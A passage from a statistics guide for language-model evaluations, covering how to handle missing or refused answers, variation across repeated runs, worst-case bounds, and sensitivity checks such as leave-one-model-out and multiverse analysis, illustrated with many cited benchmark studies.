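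*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which asks models to turn evidence into a probability, allows one retry after a network or server fault and none after a refusal, truncation or unreadable answer. Models therefore get no extra attempt when their own behaviour caused the failure.

#### Imputing

The same paper replaces each unusable answer with the prior, the probability before any evidence. One model, Luna, had 11 such answers, nine of them refusals. As a check, the paper repeats its main analysis using only cases where all the relevant answers were valid.

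Filling each gap with a single value makes the data look more complete than they are. If the evaluator fills the 80 gaps in the example with the 10% average, the rate stays at 10%, but software that counts all 400 values gives a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the 1.7 points supported by the 320 actual values. Drawing several plausible values for each gap and combining the results avoids this problem, but still depends on assumptions about the missing scores.

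#### Keeping only shared items

Comparing models only on the items that all of them answered is fairer, but it changes what the benchmark covers, because the most sensitive or difficult items are often dropped first. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their comparison of three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. No estimate changed by more than 0.008, so the choice of items did not explain the difference between the judges. The result does not show what Sonnet would have done on the items it refused.

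Keeping only the items that every model answered discards more items as models are added. If eight models each fail on a random 5% of items, only 66% of the items have an answer from every model. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gave 3,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. Dropping every question on which any of the four models had an error left 1,350. Independent error rates of about 18% for each model would explain this loss, but so would one model failing on more than half the questions. The paper's description of the panel gives only the total, not the number of errors for each model.

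The drop from 3,000 questions to 1,350 may have changed a conclusion. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 were 2.8 points apart, which Kotawala calls unresolved because 1,350 questions are too few to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. By the paper's formula, the models' gap and correlation require at most about 2,600 questions, whatever their accuracy. The original 3,000 would therefore have been enough if the gap and correlation had stayed the same.

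### Worst-case bounds

The evaluator can also calculate how far the N/A answers could move the result without assuming anything about why they are missing. Let p be the rate among valid answers and m the N/A share. Valid answers make up a share 1 − m of the total, so the known positive results make up p(1 − m) of all planned responses. If none of the N/A answers would have been positive, that is the true rate. If all of them would have been, the true rate is higher by m. It therefore lies between

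p(1 − m) and p(1 − m) + m.

With p = 10% and m = 20%, the bounds are 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% and 8% + 20% = 28%. The distance between them is always m, so scoring ten times as many responses would not bring them closer if the N/A rate stayed the same.

The bounds cover only the uncertainty from N/A answers, and the choice of items adds more. With 400 requests, the 95% Wilson interval around the lower bound of 8% starts at about 6%, and the one around the upper bound of 28% ends at about 33%. Excluding the N/A answers would give an interval of only 7% to 14%.

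The difference between two models reaches one bound if all N/A answers favour one model and the other bound if they all favour the other. The gap between the bounds equals the sum of the two models' N/A shares. Suppose Model B complied in 84 of 380 scored responses (22.1%) and had 20 N/A answers out of 400. Its true rate is between 21% and 26%, while Model A's is between 8% and 28%. B's rate could therefore be anywhere from 7 points lower than A's to 18 points higher. This 25-point range is the sum of A's 20% N/A share and B's 5%.

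Averages over groups work the same way. Suppose the scored responses give compliance rates of 30% for each open-weight model and 18% for each closed one, with N/A rates of 3% and 10%. The gap must then be between 2.9 and 15.9 points, so among these eight models the open-weight average is higher however the N/A answers are scored.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reported worst-case bounds for Sonnet's consistency score, the share of item pairs on which its verdict stayed the same after rewording. Refusals affected 130 of 500 pairs, and the bounds were 0.486 and 0.746. The gap of 0.26 is correct for 26% of pairs missing, but the bounds may not match the score of 0.584 in the paper's main table. If that score covers the other 370 pairs, the bounds should be 0.43 and 0.69. The paper may have treated unreadable answers differently in the two calculations.

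The extremes are often implausible, since it would be odd if every response the judge declined to score had complied. Evaluators can therefore calculate how extreme the N/A answers would have to be to change the conclusion. If Model B's rate is 22.1%, Model A's rate is higher only if at least 57 of A's 80 N/A responses (71%) complied, compared with 10% of its scored responses. A share that high can't be ruled out, because 60% of the N/A responses complied in the example where the judge avoided detailed instructions. Reading 20 of the 80 would help show whether the share is that high.

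When few answers are missing, the bounds can quickly show that the missing answers don't affect the conclusion. In Freyer and colleagues' study, JEV scored 0.79 points below Luna Decisions, which left two questions unanswered. The gap was 0.87 points on the questions both models answered, and it would have been 0.94 points if Luna had been right on both missing questions. All three gaps are well within the sampling error of roughly 1.7 points either way.

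### What to print

A report should give the number of N/A answers by model, condition and cause, including failures that a retry later fixed. It should state the primary rule for handling N/A answers and give the result under at least one other rule. The table shows an example for the two models above, with a reworded prompt as the second condition. Each model has 400 planned responses per condition.

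| Model and prompt | Judge declined | Truncated | Failed call | N/A rate | Compliance, N/A excluded | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 10.0% | 8.0% to 28.0% |
| A, reworded | 34 | 4 | 2 | 10% | 15.0% | 13.5% to 23.5% |
| B, original | 12 | 6 | 2 | 5% | 22.1% | 21.0% to 26.0% |
| B, reworded | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6% | 25.0% | 23.5% to 29.5% |

The lower bound is also the compliance rate when N/A answers count as non-compliance, so the last column already shows the results under a second rule. The column also gives a reason for caution about Model A's apparent 5-point rise in compliance with the reworded prompt, because the model's N/A rate halves at the same time. The model may have complied more often, or the judge may just have scored more of the compliant responses.

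The main rule for handling missing answers can depend on why they are missing. For a test of medical knowledge, an evaluator might retry failed calls, score refusals and truncated answers as wrong, and remove faulty items for every model. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores. If the choice of rule changes which model scores highest, the abstract should mention this.

Evaluators should also disclose departures from the rule, even small ones. Eriksson and colleagues had planned to retry failed calls up to three times but did not retry the 84 GPT-5 calls that returned nothing. They report this, along with the fact that every affected average still included four of its five answers. They had also kept every raw reply, so they could correct the parser's much larger error without calling the model again.

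## How should variation between repeated runs be reported?

A repeat, unlike a retry, asks the model a question again even though the first answer was usable. The second answer may differ, and a two-point lead in one run can disappear in the next, so evaluators should report how much their results vary by chance alone. They use several measures of this variation, and a model can look very steady on one measure while half its individual results change.

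### Why identical settings give different answers

Language models usually generate text by sampling words partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how often they sample less probable ones. Repeated answers often differ even at a temperature of zero, where the lack of random sampling should make them identical.

*The Dice Roll Method* lists floating-point arithmetic, batching and hardware as three technical causes of variation between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order can change with the type of chip or with the size of the batch, which is the group of customers' requests that a provider processes together. These tiny differences can change which of two almost tied words the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. A provider can also change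 its servers or safety filters without changing the model's version number, so runs made weeks apart may differ for reasons other than chance.

Agent runs can diverge even more, because one different early command can lead to a different solution. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs diverged within the first few percent of their output.

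Some evaluators suppress the variation by lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls both methods brittle because they work only on exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so a test at temperature zero may not show how a product performs at a higher temperature.

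### Four measures of repeat stability

Suppose a model answers 200 items and gets 70% right on average. It always solves some items, always fails others, and is inconsistent on the rest. The *item variance* measures how much its chance of a correct answer differs between items, and the *run variance* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. If these are 0.15 and 0.06, they add up to 0.21, the total variance of right-or-wrong answers at 70% accuracy (0.7 × 0.3).

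| Measure | Value in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score over runs | 1.7 points | The choice of items, and changes that cancel out |
| Share of items whose verdict changes | 12% over two runs, 18% over three | Whether the changes affect the score |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.71 | The size of the variation in points |
| Agreement of rankings | Depends on the other models | How far apart the models are |

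The *standard deviation over runs* is the most common of these figures. Its expected value here is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points. It can be small even when many verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point quality index, although 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

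Three runs give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the observed value. *EvoWeb* (2026), a coding benchmark with 32 applications, warns that its three-run standard deviations are coarse and don't include variation from the choice of applications.

Wang points out that answers to individual items give a more precise estimate of the variation between runs, because each item adds evidence of how much repeated answers vary. This method assumes that the items vary independently, which fails if, say, a slow server cuts off many answers in one run. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple right-or-wrong sampling predicts, especially for agents. Printing the score of every run lets readers compare the item-based estimate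 with one based on the run scores.

The *share of items whose verdict changes* is easier to interpret, but it grows with the number of runs, so a report should always give that number too. In the example, two runs disagree on an average of 12% of the items (2 × 0.06), and three runs fail to agree on an average of 18% (3 × 0.06). In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), between 23.1% and 50.8% of the 65 tasks received both a zero and a positive score within three runs, depending on the configuration.

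The *intraclass correlation*, used earlier for one model's answers to different items, here measures how similar repeated answers to the same item are. It is the item variance divided by the total variance, or 0.15/0.21 in the example. A value of 1 means that repeats always agree. The correlation also rises when items differ more in difficulty, even if repeated answers are equally noisy, so it's hard to compare between benchmarks.

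*Harness-IF* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.725 for the scores of 12 agents and 0.599 for single items. An agent's accuracy on one item varied by an average of 15.6 points over three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst agents overall. The paper concludes that one round cannot distinguish agents ranked next to each other. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because an agent's overall score averages many items and so varies much less between rounds than its accuracy on one.

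*Agreement of rankings* is usually reported as a rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), τ between rounds was 0.79 to 0.86 for eight agents, so two or three of the 28 pairs changed order. The same agents were first, second and last in every round. Rankings like this can be stable simply because the models' scores are far apart.

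### How much do more runs reduce the error?

For N items and R runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

(item variance + run variance / R) / N.

With one run, the variance of the score is (0.15 + 0.06)/200, so the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Three runs lower it to 2.9 points, but more runs can't bring it below 2.7 because they repeat the same items. The 1.7-point standard deviation across runs is only about half the standard error of a single run, so an evaluator who reports "70% ± 1.7" without saying what the 1.7 means makes the result look much more certain than it is.

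If a claim covers only the tested items, item variance does not contribute to the standard error, and averaging three runs reduces the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.0.

Repeats help much more in paired comparisons, because subtracting the two models' scores item by item cancels the effect of shared item difficulty but leaves the run variance. The chance variations in the two models' answers are independent, so their run variances add.

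If a second model has the same variances as the first, and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across items, the difference between their scores has an item variance of 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 and a run variance of 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12.

| Runs | One model's score | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
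| 3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The figures are standard errors in percentage points. Going from one run to three cuts the standard error of a single score by 10% and that of the paired difference by 32%.

Wang measured how much the choice of items and the randomness of answers each contribute to the standard error, for many pairs of models on several benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error due to the choice of items was typically less than half of that due to random answers, once the models were paired. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing the models or averaging over repeated answers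 lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces error less at lower temperatures, because the answers vary less between runs. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, randomness in the answers contributed most of the error at a temperature of 0.8, but the choice of items contributed most at 0.2. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or harmful behaviour.

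To calculate the standard error, the evaluator averages each item's R scores (or the R differences between two models), takes the standard deviation of those averages across the N items, and divides by √N. The result already includes error from both the sampling of items and the variation between runs.

Separating item variance from run variance requires subtracting the run variance that remains after averaging. With three runs, the averages in the paired example have a variance of 0.07, which is the true item variance of 0.03 plus a remaining run variance of 0.12/3 = 0.04. An evaluator who skips this subtraction will get an item variance more than twice the true value and underestimate how much further runs would help. In one of Wang's tests with five answers per question, skipping it gave an error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

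### How often does one run give the wrong ranking?

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including Grok-4, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered 105 maths problems three times at a temperature of 0.7. The four conditions varied the language of the problems (Spanish or English) and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

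In 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined. (The paper describes 12 "slices" but only four conditions, so each slice is presumably one run in one condition.) Adding a second run removed about 83% of these inversions. The average standard error of a score fell by only about 5%, from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0285 with two and 0.0273 with three.

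These results are consistent because all the models answered the same 105 problems. The choice of problems causes most of the error in each score, but it can't change the ranking from one run to the next. Only randomness in the models' answers can do that, and averaging over repeated runs reduces its effect. The 5% reduction is also closer to the 11% that the formula above predicts for the paper's average intraclass correlation of 0.68 than to the 42% predicted by the 1/√R law that the paper mentions.

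The 83% figure probably overstates the benefit of a second run, because the three-run ranking used as the truth includes the runs being tested. Two runs supply two-thirds of that ranking, and three runs match it by definition. A fair test would compare the first runs with a separate set of runs. The definition of instability is also strict, since one swap among 28 pairs is enough to make a ranking unstable, even if the two models have nearly equal scores.

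Using three runs instead of one did not change which differences were statistically significant. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between most of the models. They also say that every model differed significantly from Grok-4, but this conflicts with their own result for o3-mini. Its odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times Grok-4's, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.17, which includes 1. Single runs are therefore most likely to mislead when readers treat a small difference in rank as meaningful.

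*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents four times on each of 212 tasks that contained a safety risk, such as an instruction to leak a password. It measured how stable the models' ranking was by calculating rank correlations between all six pairs of runs. The 11 models' rates of harm in a single run ranged from 16.6% to 86.3%, and the standard deviations over runs were 0.40 to 1.22 percentage points. Two pairs of neighbouring models were less than a point apart. If the models within each of those pairs swapped places between two runs, the rank correlation would still be 0.98.

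In Feng and colleagues' study, the four runs gave mixed results in about 18% of the combinations of task, model and surrounding software. Their main score counts a task as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm, so mixed results make the rate rise with the number of runs. The overall rate was 46.0% with one run and 55.0% with four. The agents were equally safe in both calculations, so rates of this kind are comparable only when they use the same number of runs.

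A ranking that holds across repeated runs can still depend on which prompts are used. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they listed the rules and conditions in a prompt, then redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The top two models kept their places in 68% of the usable draws, the four in the middle in 27% to 48%, and the last in 99%. The top model's score was based on three prompts and the second model's on 22.

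### When some runs are missing

Sarkar's study also included a larger test that ran 11 models three times on each of 19 prompts, for 627 planned outputs. Only 557 were available for analysis. Sarkar argues that the other 70 were not missing at random, because a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again.

Measuring stability across repeated runs requires at least two answers from the same model to the same prompt. Of the 209 model-prompt pairs, 156 had three answers, 40 had two, nine had one and four had none, so the analysis excluded 13 pairs. If models are least consistent on the prompts where they often fail, the remaining pairs will overstate their stability. Even so, stability was low, with two runs sharing on average only 22% of all the items that either listed.

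An evaluator can avoid part of this bias by counting "N/A" as a verdict, so that an item scored right, N/A and right over three runs counts as changed. The evaluator should also report how many items had complete runs for each model and how they treated the rest.

### Stable answers can be wrong

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked them to choose the 20 most promising of 127 genes. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of zero and chose the same 20 genes every time. Riasat then compared two wordings of the request. Gemini 3's two lists had three genes in common, GPT-5.2's had 17, and Claude Opus 4.5's were identical. Ten runs with one wording would not have shown that Gemini's answer depended on the wording.

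The rewording was small, but it changed the task from using both the size of each gene's effect and its statistical evidence to ranking mainly by size. Some change in the lists was therefore correct, and Claude's identical lists may have been the worse response.

Claude's results are better evidence that a model can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In another ranking task, Claude named 20 genes per run that did not appear in the table. Because the invented names recurred from run to run, more repeats would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

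Less extreme cases can mislead a buyer. In Sarkar's study, mistral-large-3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller ministral-3, but it found only 84% of the rules that the prompts explicitly marked, compared with 94% for ministral-3. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to code such as faster execution, reports that its agents' results barely varied over five runs, but notes that this doesn't mean the improvements were large.

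### Repeats do not add models

Running each of eight models three times doesn't add any models to the sample. If true scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the first section, using three runs of each model instead of one reduces the standard error of the average, as an estimate for models in general on the 200 tested items, only from 3.59 points to 3.55.

Treating each run as a separate model can produce misleading results that look very convincing. Suppose four open-weight models all score above four closed ones. Entering three runs of each model as 12 observations against 12 would lower the p-value from 0.029 to less than one in a million, even though the evaluator has tested no additional models. The evaluator should average each model's runs first and enter one score per model.

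### How many runs to make

If more items are available, they are usually a better use of money than repeats. With a budget of 600 answers per model, 200 items answered three times give a standard error of 2.9 points, while 600 different items answered once give 1.9. In the paired comparison, the standard error is 1.9 points with repeats and 1.6 with new items. Repeats make more sense when the benchmark has no more items, when new items are expensive to write, or when users need to know whether a model will behave the same way twice.

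Even then, evaluators need at least two runs to estimate the run variance. Three runs are a reasonable default for a small panel because they also show whether one run was unusual. Evaluators can use a pilot to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. *The Dice Roll Method* suggests setting the number of runs to four times the run variance divided by the item variance. In the running example this is 1.6, which rounds up to two runs. With that many runs, about 80% of the variance in the items' average scores reflects real differences between items.

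The first version of that protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, but those recommendations were withdrawn after they were found to rest on synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two runs were enough for 250 questions about brands, while five runs were far too few to distinguish five versions of a single question. These data come from one research group with a commercial interest in the method, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust any fixed number of runs recommended for all evaluations.

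The number of runs needed for a close comparison depends on the smallest difference that matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, as expected when variation between runs is the only source of error, so these figures suit a claim about the benchmark's 500 tasks. In the paired example with 200 items, 12 runs would give 80% power to detect a 2-point difference on the tested items, but no number of runs would give that power for a claim about similar items.

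### What to print

The main result should be the average over all runs, with an interval that covers both items and runs. The scores of the individual runs and the number of changed verdicts can go beside it:

"Model A scored 70.0% (95% interval 64.3 to 75.7, accounting for variation across items and runs). Its three runs scored 68.5%, 70.0% and 71.5%, and the verdict changed between runs on 36 of 200 items."

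Reporting the best run instead of the average inflates the result. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, taking each task's best score from three runs raised the overall average from 34.8 to 53.7. The higher figure is useful only if the user can recognise the best of several attempts. For users who need an agent to succeed every time, a better supplement to the average is the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs, as in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026).

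A report that compares two scores should show how much their difference varies between runs, because the variation in each score doesn't determine this. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary precautions by coding agents, gives the paired effect in each of three runs, the combined estimate, and the range of effects across runs. It also tests whether the effect changed from run to run (p = 0.43). The three separate estimates are more informative than this test, because a high p-value doesn't prove that the effect was constant. For a ranking, the report can list the pairs of models that changed places between runs. With eight models, this list takes no more room than a rank correlation.

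Readers also need the temperature, any fixed seed, the exact model version and the date of each run. Evaluators should save every raw answer, because they may not be able to collect more later. When Sarkar checked the eight ranked models about ten weeks after testing them, the provider had withdrawn four.

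## Which choices belong in a sensitivity check?

In a sensitivity check, an evaluator recomputes a result under other reasonable specifications to see how far it moves. An evaluator who has saved every raw answer can, for example, score the same answers again with another judge or another rule for N/A answers. The lowest and highest results form the *sensitivity range*. Repeated runs can't provide this range because they all use the same specification.

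### Noise and dependence on a choice

Noise is variation that comes from chance, for example in which items are in the benchmark or which words the model samples. Collecting more data reduces noise but not a result's dependence on the evaluator's choices, because the same judge grades every new answer with the same scoring rule.

Suppose one judge would mark 30% of a model's responses as compliant over unlimited requests, while the average over all the judges the evaluator could reasonably have used is 27%. With 100 requests, the usual 95% interval contains that average in about 90% of evaluations. With 400 requests it does so in 74%, and with 4,000 in fewer than 2%, because more requests narrow the interval around that judge's 30% rather than the 27% average.

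Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models, each given five wordings of the instructions, scored 4,676 of these answer pairs. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time.

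### Total evaluation error

Messing's framework, *total evaluation error*, estimates how much each part of an evaluation contributes to the uncertainty of the final score. It adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate the sources of error in test scores. The evaluator first runs a small pilot in which several judges, each with several wordings, score the same items. A mixed model then splits the variance among items, wordings, judges and their combinations. With N items, V wordings and M judges, the variance of the average score is roughly

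σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(NM) + …

Adding items doesn't reduce the judge term, because only the terms that involve items have N in the denominator. The evaluator can reduce the judge term only by adding judges.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit for which Messing works on contract. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about individual items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Here and in an application on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

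The figure for wording is a little misleading, because the combination of wording and judge accounted for a further 12.4%. Rewording the instructions moved the judges in different directions, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average, which would not happen for an evaluator who uses a single judge.

The percentages also depend on the size of the evaluation. With ten times as many items, the item terms would shrink and the judges' strictness would account for about two-thirds of the remaining variance. Three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges vary in general, but the result did not depend on any one of them. Together, the judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance with all three judges, and between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped each judge in turn.

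MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key removes the need for a judge, gave almost the opposite result. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and everything related to prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. An evaluator who wants a more precise MMLU score should therefore add questions. AILuminate users should add judges instead. Using three judges and three wordings for AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the full set of combinations would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

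Evaluators can handle such a choice by averaging over several options or by reporting the result under each one. Averaging works well for prompt wording, because anyone can write more wordings of the same instruction. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) recommends drawing wordings at random and estimating how many are needed for a 90% chance that the average is within one point of its true value. The number needed varied by model and benchmark. The paper also found that the scores of five leading models of early 2025 overlapped so much across wordings that an evaluator could often pick a wording to suggest a particular ranking.

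Averaging is less helpful when the options reflect a real disagreement. If one judge counts a vague recipe for a weapon as compliance and another does not, averaging their scores hides the disagreement, which is what readers most need to know about.

### Six choices to vary

| Choice | A reasonable variant | A variant that changes the question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Another phrasing of the same instruction | A prompt that no longer specifies the answer format |
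| Judge | Another judge model with the same scoring rules | A judge that scores politeness as well as compliance |
| Scoring threshold | Compliance starts at 4 instead of 3 on a five-point scale | Any answer other than an outright refusal counts as compliance |
| Item subset | Leave out one topic at a time | Keep only the items on which the expected pattern appears |
| N/A rule | Score truncated answers as wrong instead of excluding them | Exclude refusals from a test of refusal |
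| Set of models | Leave out one model at a time | Leave out every model that contradicts the hypothesis |

Only new wordings and new models require more model answers. The evaluator can make the other changes using saved answers, although running another judge also costs money. The worst-case bounds described earlier show the largest change that any N/A rule could produce.

Some choices turn out not to affect the results. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) gave each of nine models a hazard score that combined several kinds of medical error, each with its own weight. Six alternative schemes changed the weights by up to 50%, and all of them produced the same ranking of the models. A reader who disagrees with the original weights can still use the ranking.

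### Which variants to admit

A variant belongs in the check if it measures the same thing as the main specification and the evaluator could have defended it before seeing any results. In practice, evaluators can ask whether they would have accepted the variant as the main specification.

Messing requires that prompt variants keep the same task or scoring rules, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. In the MMLU study, a fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. If Messing had included it and scored those responses as wrong, the share of variance related to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, mostly because responses were cut off.

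An evaluator can show that a variant was defensible in advance by pointing to earlier use. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) included only settings with a documented source, either in the defaults of benchmarks and evaluation software or in research on how practice varies. They also recorded the list of settings, the permitted combinations and the main measure before looking at results. They disclose that they made some choices afterwards, including which comparisons to highlight.

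An evaluator who rejects a variant should still name it and give the reason, as Messing does for the fifth wording. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator dropped it because it was faulty or because its results were inconvenient.

### Removing one model at a time

The leave-one-model-out check treats the set of models as another choice. The evaluator computes the result with all the models, then recomputes it once without each model, keeping everything else the same. The report gives the lowest and highest results and names the models whose removal produced them.

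In a small panel, one model can determine the result. Suppose the four open-weight models in the running example comply with 18%, 20%, 22% and 60% of harmful requests, and the four closed ones with 18% on average. The open-weight average is 30%, so the gap is 12 points. Without the model at 60%, the average falls to 20% and the gap to 2 points. In a group of 40 where the other 39 averaged 20%, the same model would raise the average by only one point. Correlations are just as fragile. In Jittham's study, removing GPT-4.1 reversed the sign of the correlation.

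*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) provides a real example. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if the answer depends on it. To test this, Pan and Pan changed an intermediate value in arithmetic tasks and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. Some evaluators score faithfulness only on tasks that the model originally got right, and Pan and Pan examined how much this restriction changes the score.

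The restriction raised the score for all four models that sometimes answered wrongly, by 1.6 points for GLM-5.2, 2.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 7.4 for GLM-5.3. The main analysis, chosen in advance, pooled 1,600 tasks, 1,000 of them from GLM-5.3. Its estimate was 5.19 standard errors from zero (z = 5.19), and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level.

| Model removed | Tasks left | z |
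|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 5.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,500 | 5.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,400 | 5.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,300 | 4.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | 600 | 2.24 |

Pan and Pan report the first and last rows, and the others can be calculated from their published rates. The result is still significant without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025) but much weaker. Most of the fall in z is due to having less data, since z would drop to about 3.1 even if the association were equally strong in the remaining tasks. The rest is due to a weaker association in the other three models. If each model counts equally, the average increase is about 4 points, and it stays between roughly 3 and 5 points whichever model is left out.

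The finding therefore holds for these four models and doesn't depend entirely on GLM-5.3. The check doesn't show that it holds for other models, because the four come from two companies and are too few for a sign test to reach significance.

#### Reading the results of the check

When a sensitivity check leaves out a model, evaluators should compare the estimates rather than the p-values, because removing a model also reduces statistical power. If the evaluation compares four models with four others, removing any one raises the permutation test's smallest possible p-value from 0.029 to 0.057, so a result that was significant at the 0.05 level will always lose significance, however large the gap.

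*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports a negative correlation across 14 models between size and how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe. The correlation stayed negative and significant in all 14 checks, each of which removed one model. The largest p-value, 0.026, came from removing the largest model, which also had the highest proportion of severe errors. Because the checks share almost all their data, they are not 14 independent confirmations, but they do show that this one extreme model did not create the pattern.

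With few models, a rank correlation can take only a few values, so its range in a sensitivity check needs interpretation. *CausalVerify* (2026) tested seven models on causal analysis and compared their ranking by whether their code ran with their ranking by whether its results were correct. Leaving out one model at a time gave a Kendall's τ of 0.733 to 0.867. The remaining six models form 15 pairs, so the two rankings ordered two pairs differently at 0.733 and one pair differently at 0.867. The paper presents these figures as descriptive, which is appropriate for so few models.

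Removing one model at a time can miss the influence of closely related models. In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers on every item that both answered, so removing one leaves the other's matching answers in the data. The evaluator should remove related models together. Merrill and colleagues did this to test their finding that more capable models make worse forecasts of explosive growth. Their 28 models included two names for the same Mistral model and three sizes of GPT-5. They left out one company at a time, and separately kept only one model from each of 16 release lineages. They also tried keeping only one model from each of seven companies, and the correlation became stronger.

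Evaluators should not drop a model from the main analysis just because the result depends on it. The result for the model at 60% in the example may be the study's most important finding. Evaluators should report the gap between the groups with and without that model, and say that the gap comes mainly from it.

### Varying several choices at once

Changing one choice at a time can miss problems that appear only in combination. Suppose the 12-point compliance gap between open-weight and closed models shrinks by 7 points with another judge, by 6 if N/A answers count as compliance, by 2 with a stricter threshold and by 1 with another wording. No single change reverses the gap. But if the effects add up, changing both the judge and the N/A rule makes the closed models comply 1 point more often than the open-weight models.

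A *multiverse analysis* runs every admissible combination. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, credit Steegen and colleagues (2016) for the method and Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) for the closely related specification curve, a chart that sorts all the estimates by size and marks the choices behind each one. In the example, four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 specifications, which the evaluator can summarize in three figures:

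- The sensitivity range is −4 to 12 points.
- The gap is positive in 12 of the 16 specifications.
- The judge moves the result most, from an average gap of 7.5 points with one judge to 0.5 with the other.

The last figure is often the most useful, because readers can read the answers on which the two judges disagreed and decide which judge was right. The N/A rule matters almost as much here, with average gaps of 7 points and 1 point, so it is worth mentioning too.

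Gao and Xiao used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten published studies in management, finance and economics, producing 1,755 estimates in total. One agent listed the possible choices, and a separate agent screened them for validity before anyone computed an estimate. Depending on the study, 22% to 100% of the valid specifications agreed with the direction of the published finding, but far fewer were also statistically significant. In one study, 95% had the same direction as the published finding but only 3% were significant. The choice that mattered most in that study was how to group related observations when computing standard errors. The same problem arises in AI evaluations when a model's answers are counted as independent.

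Gao and Xiao keep the ten studies anonymous to protect their authors' reputations, so outsiders can't easily check the agents' judgements of validity. This matters because the agents rejected the original authors' main specification in three cases.

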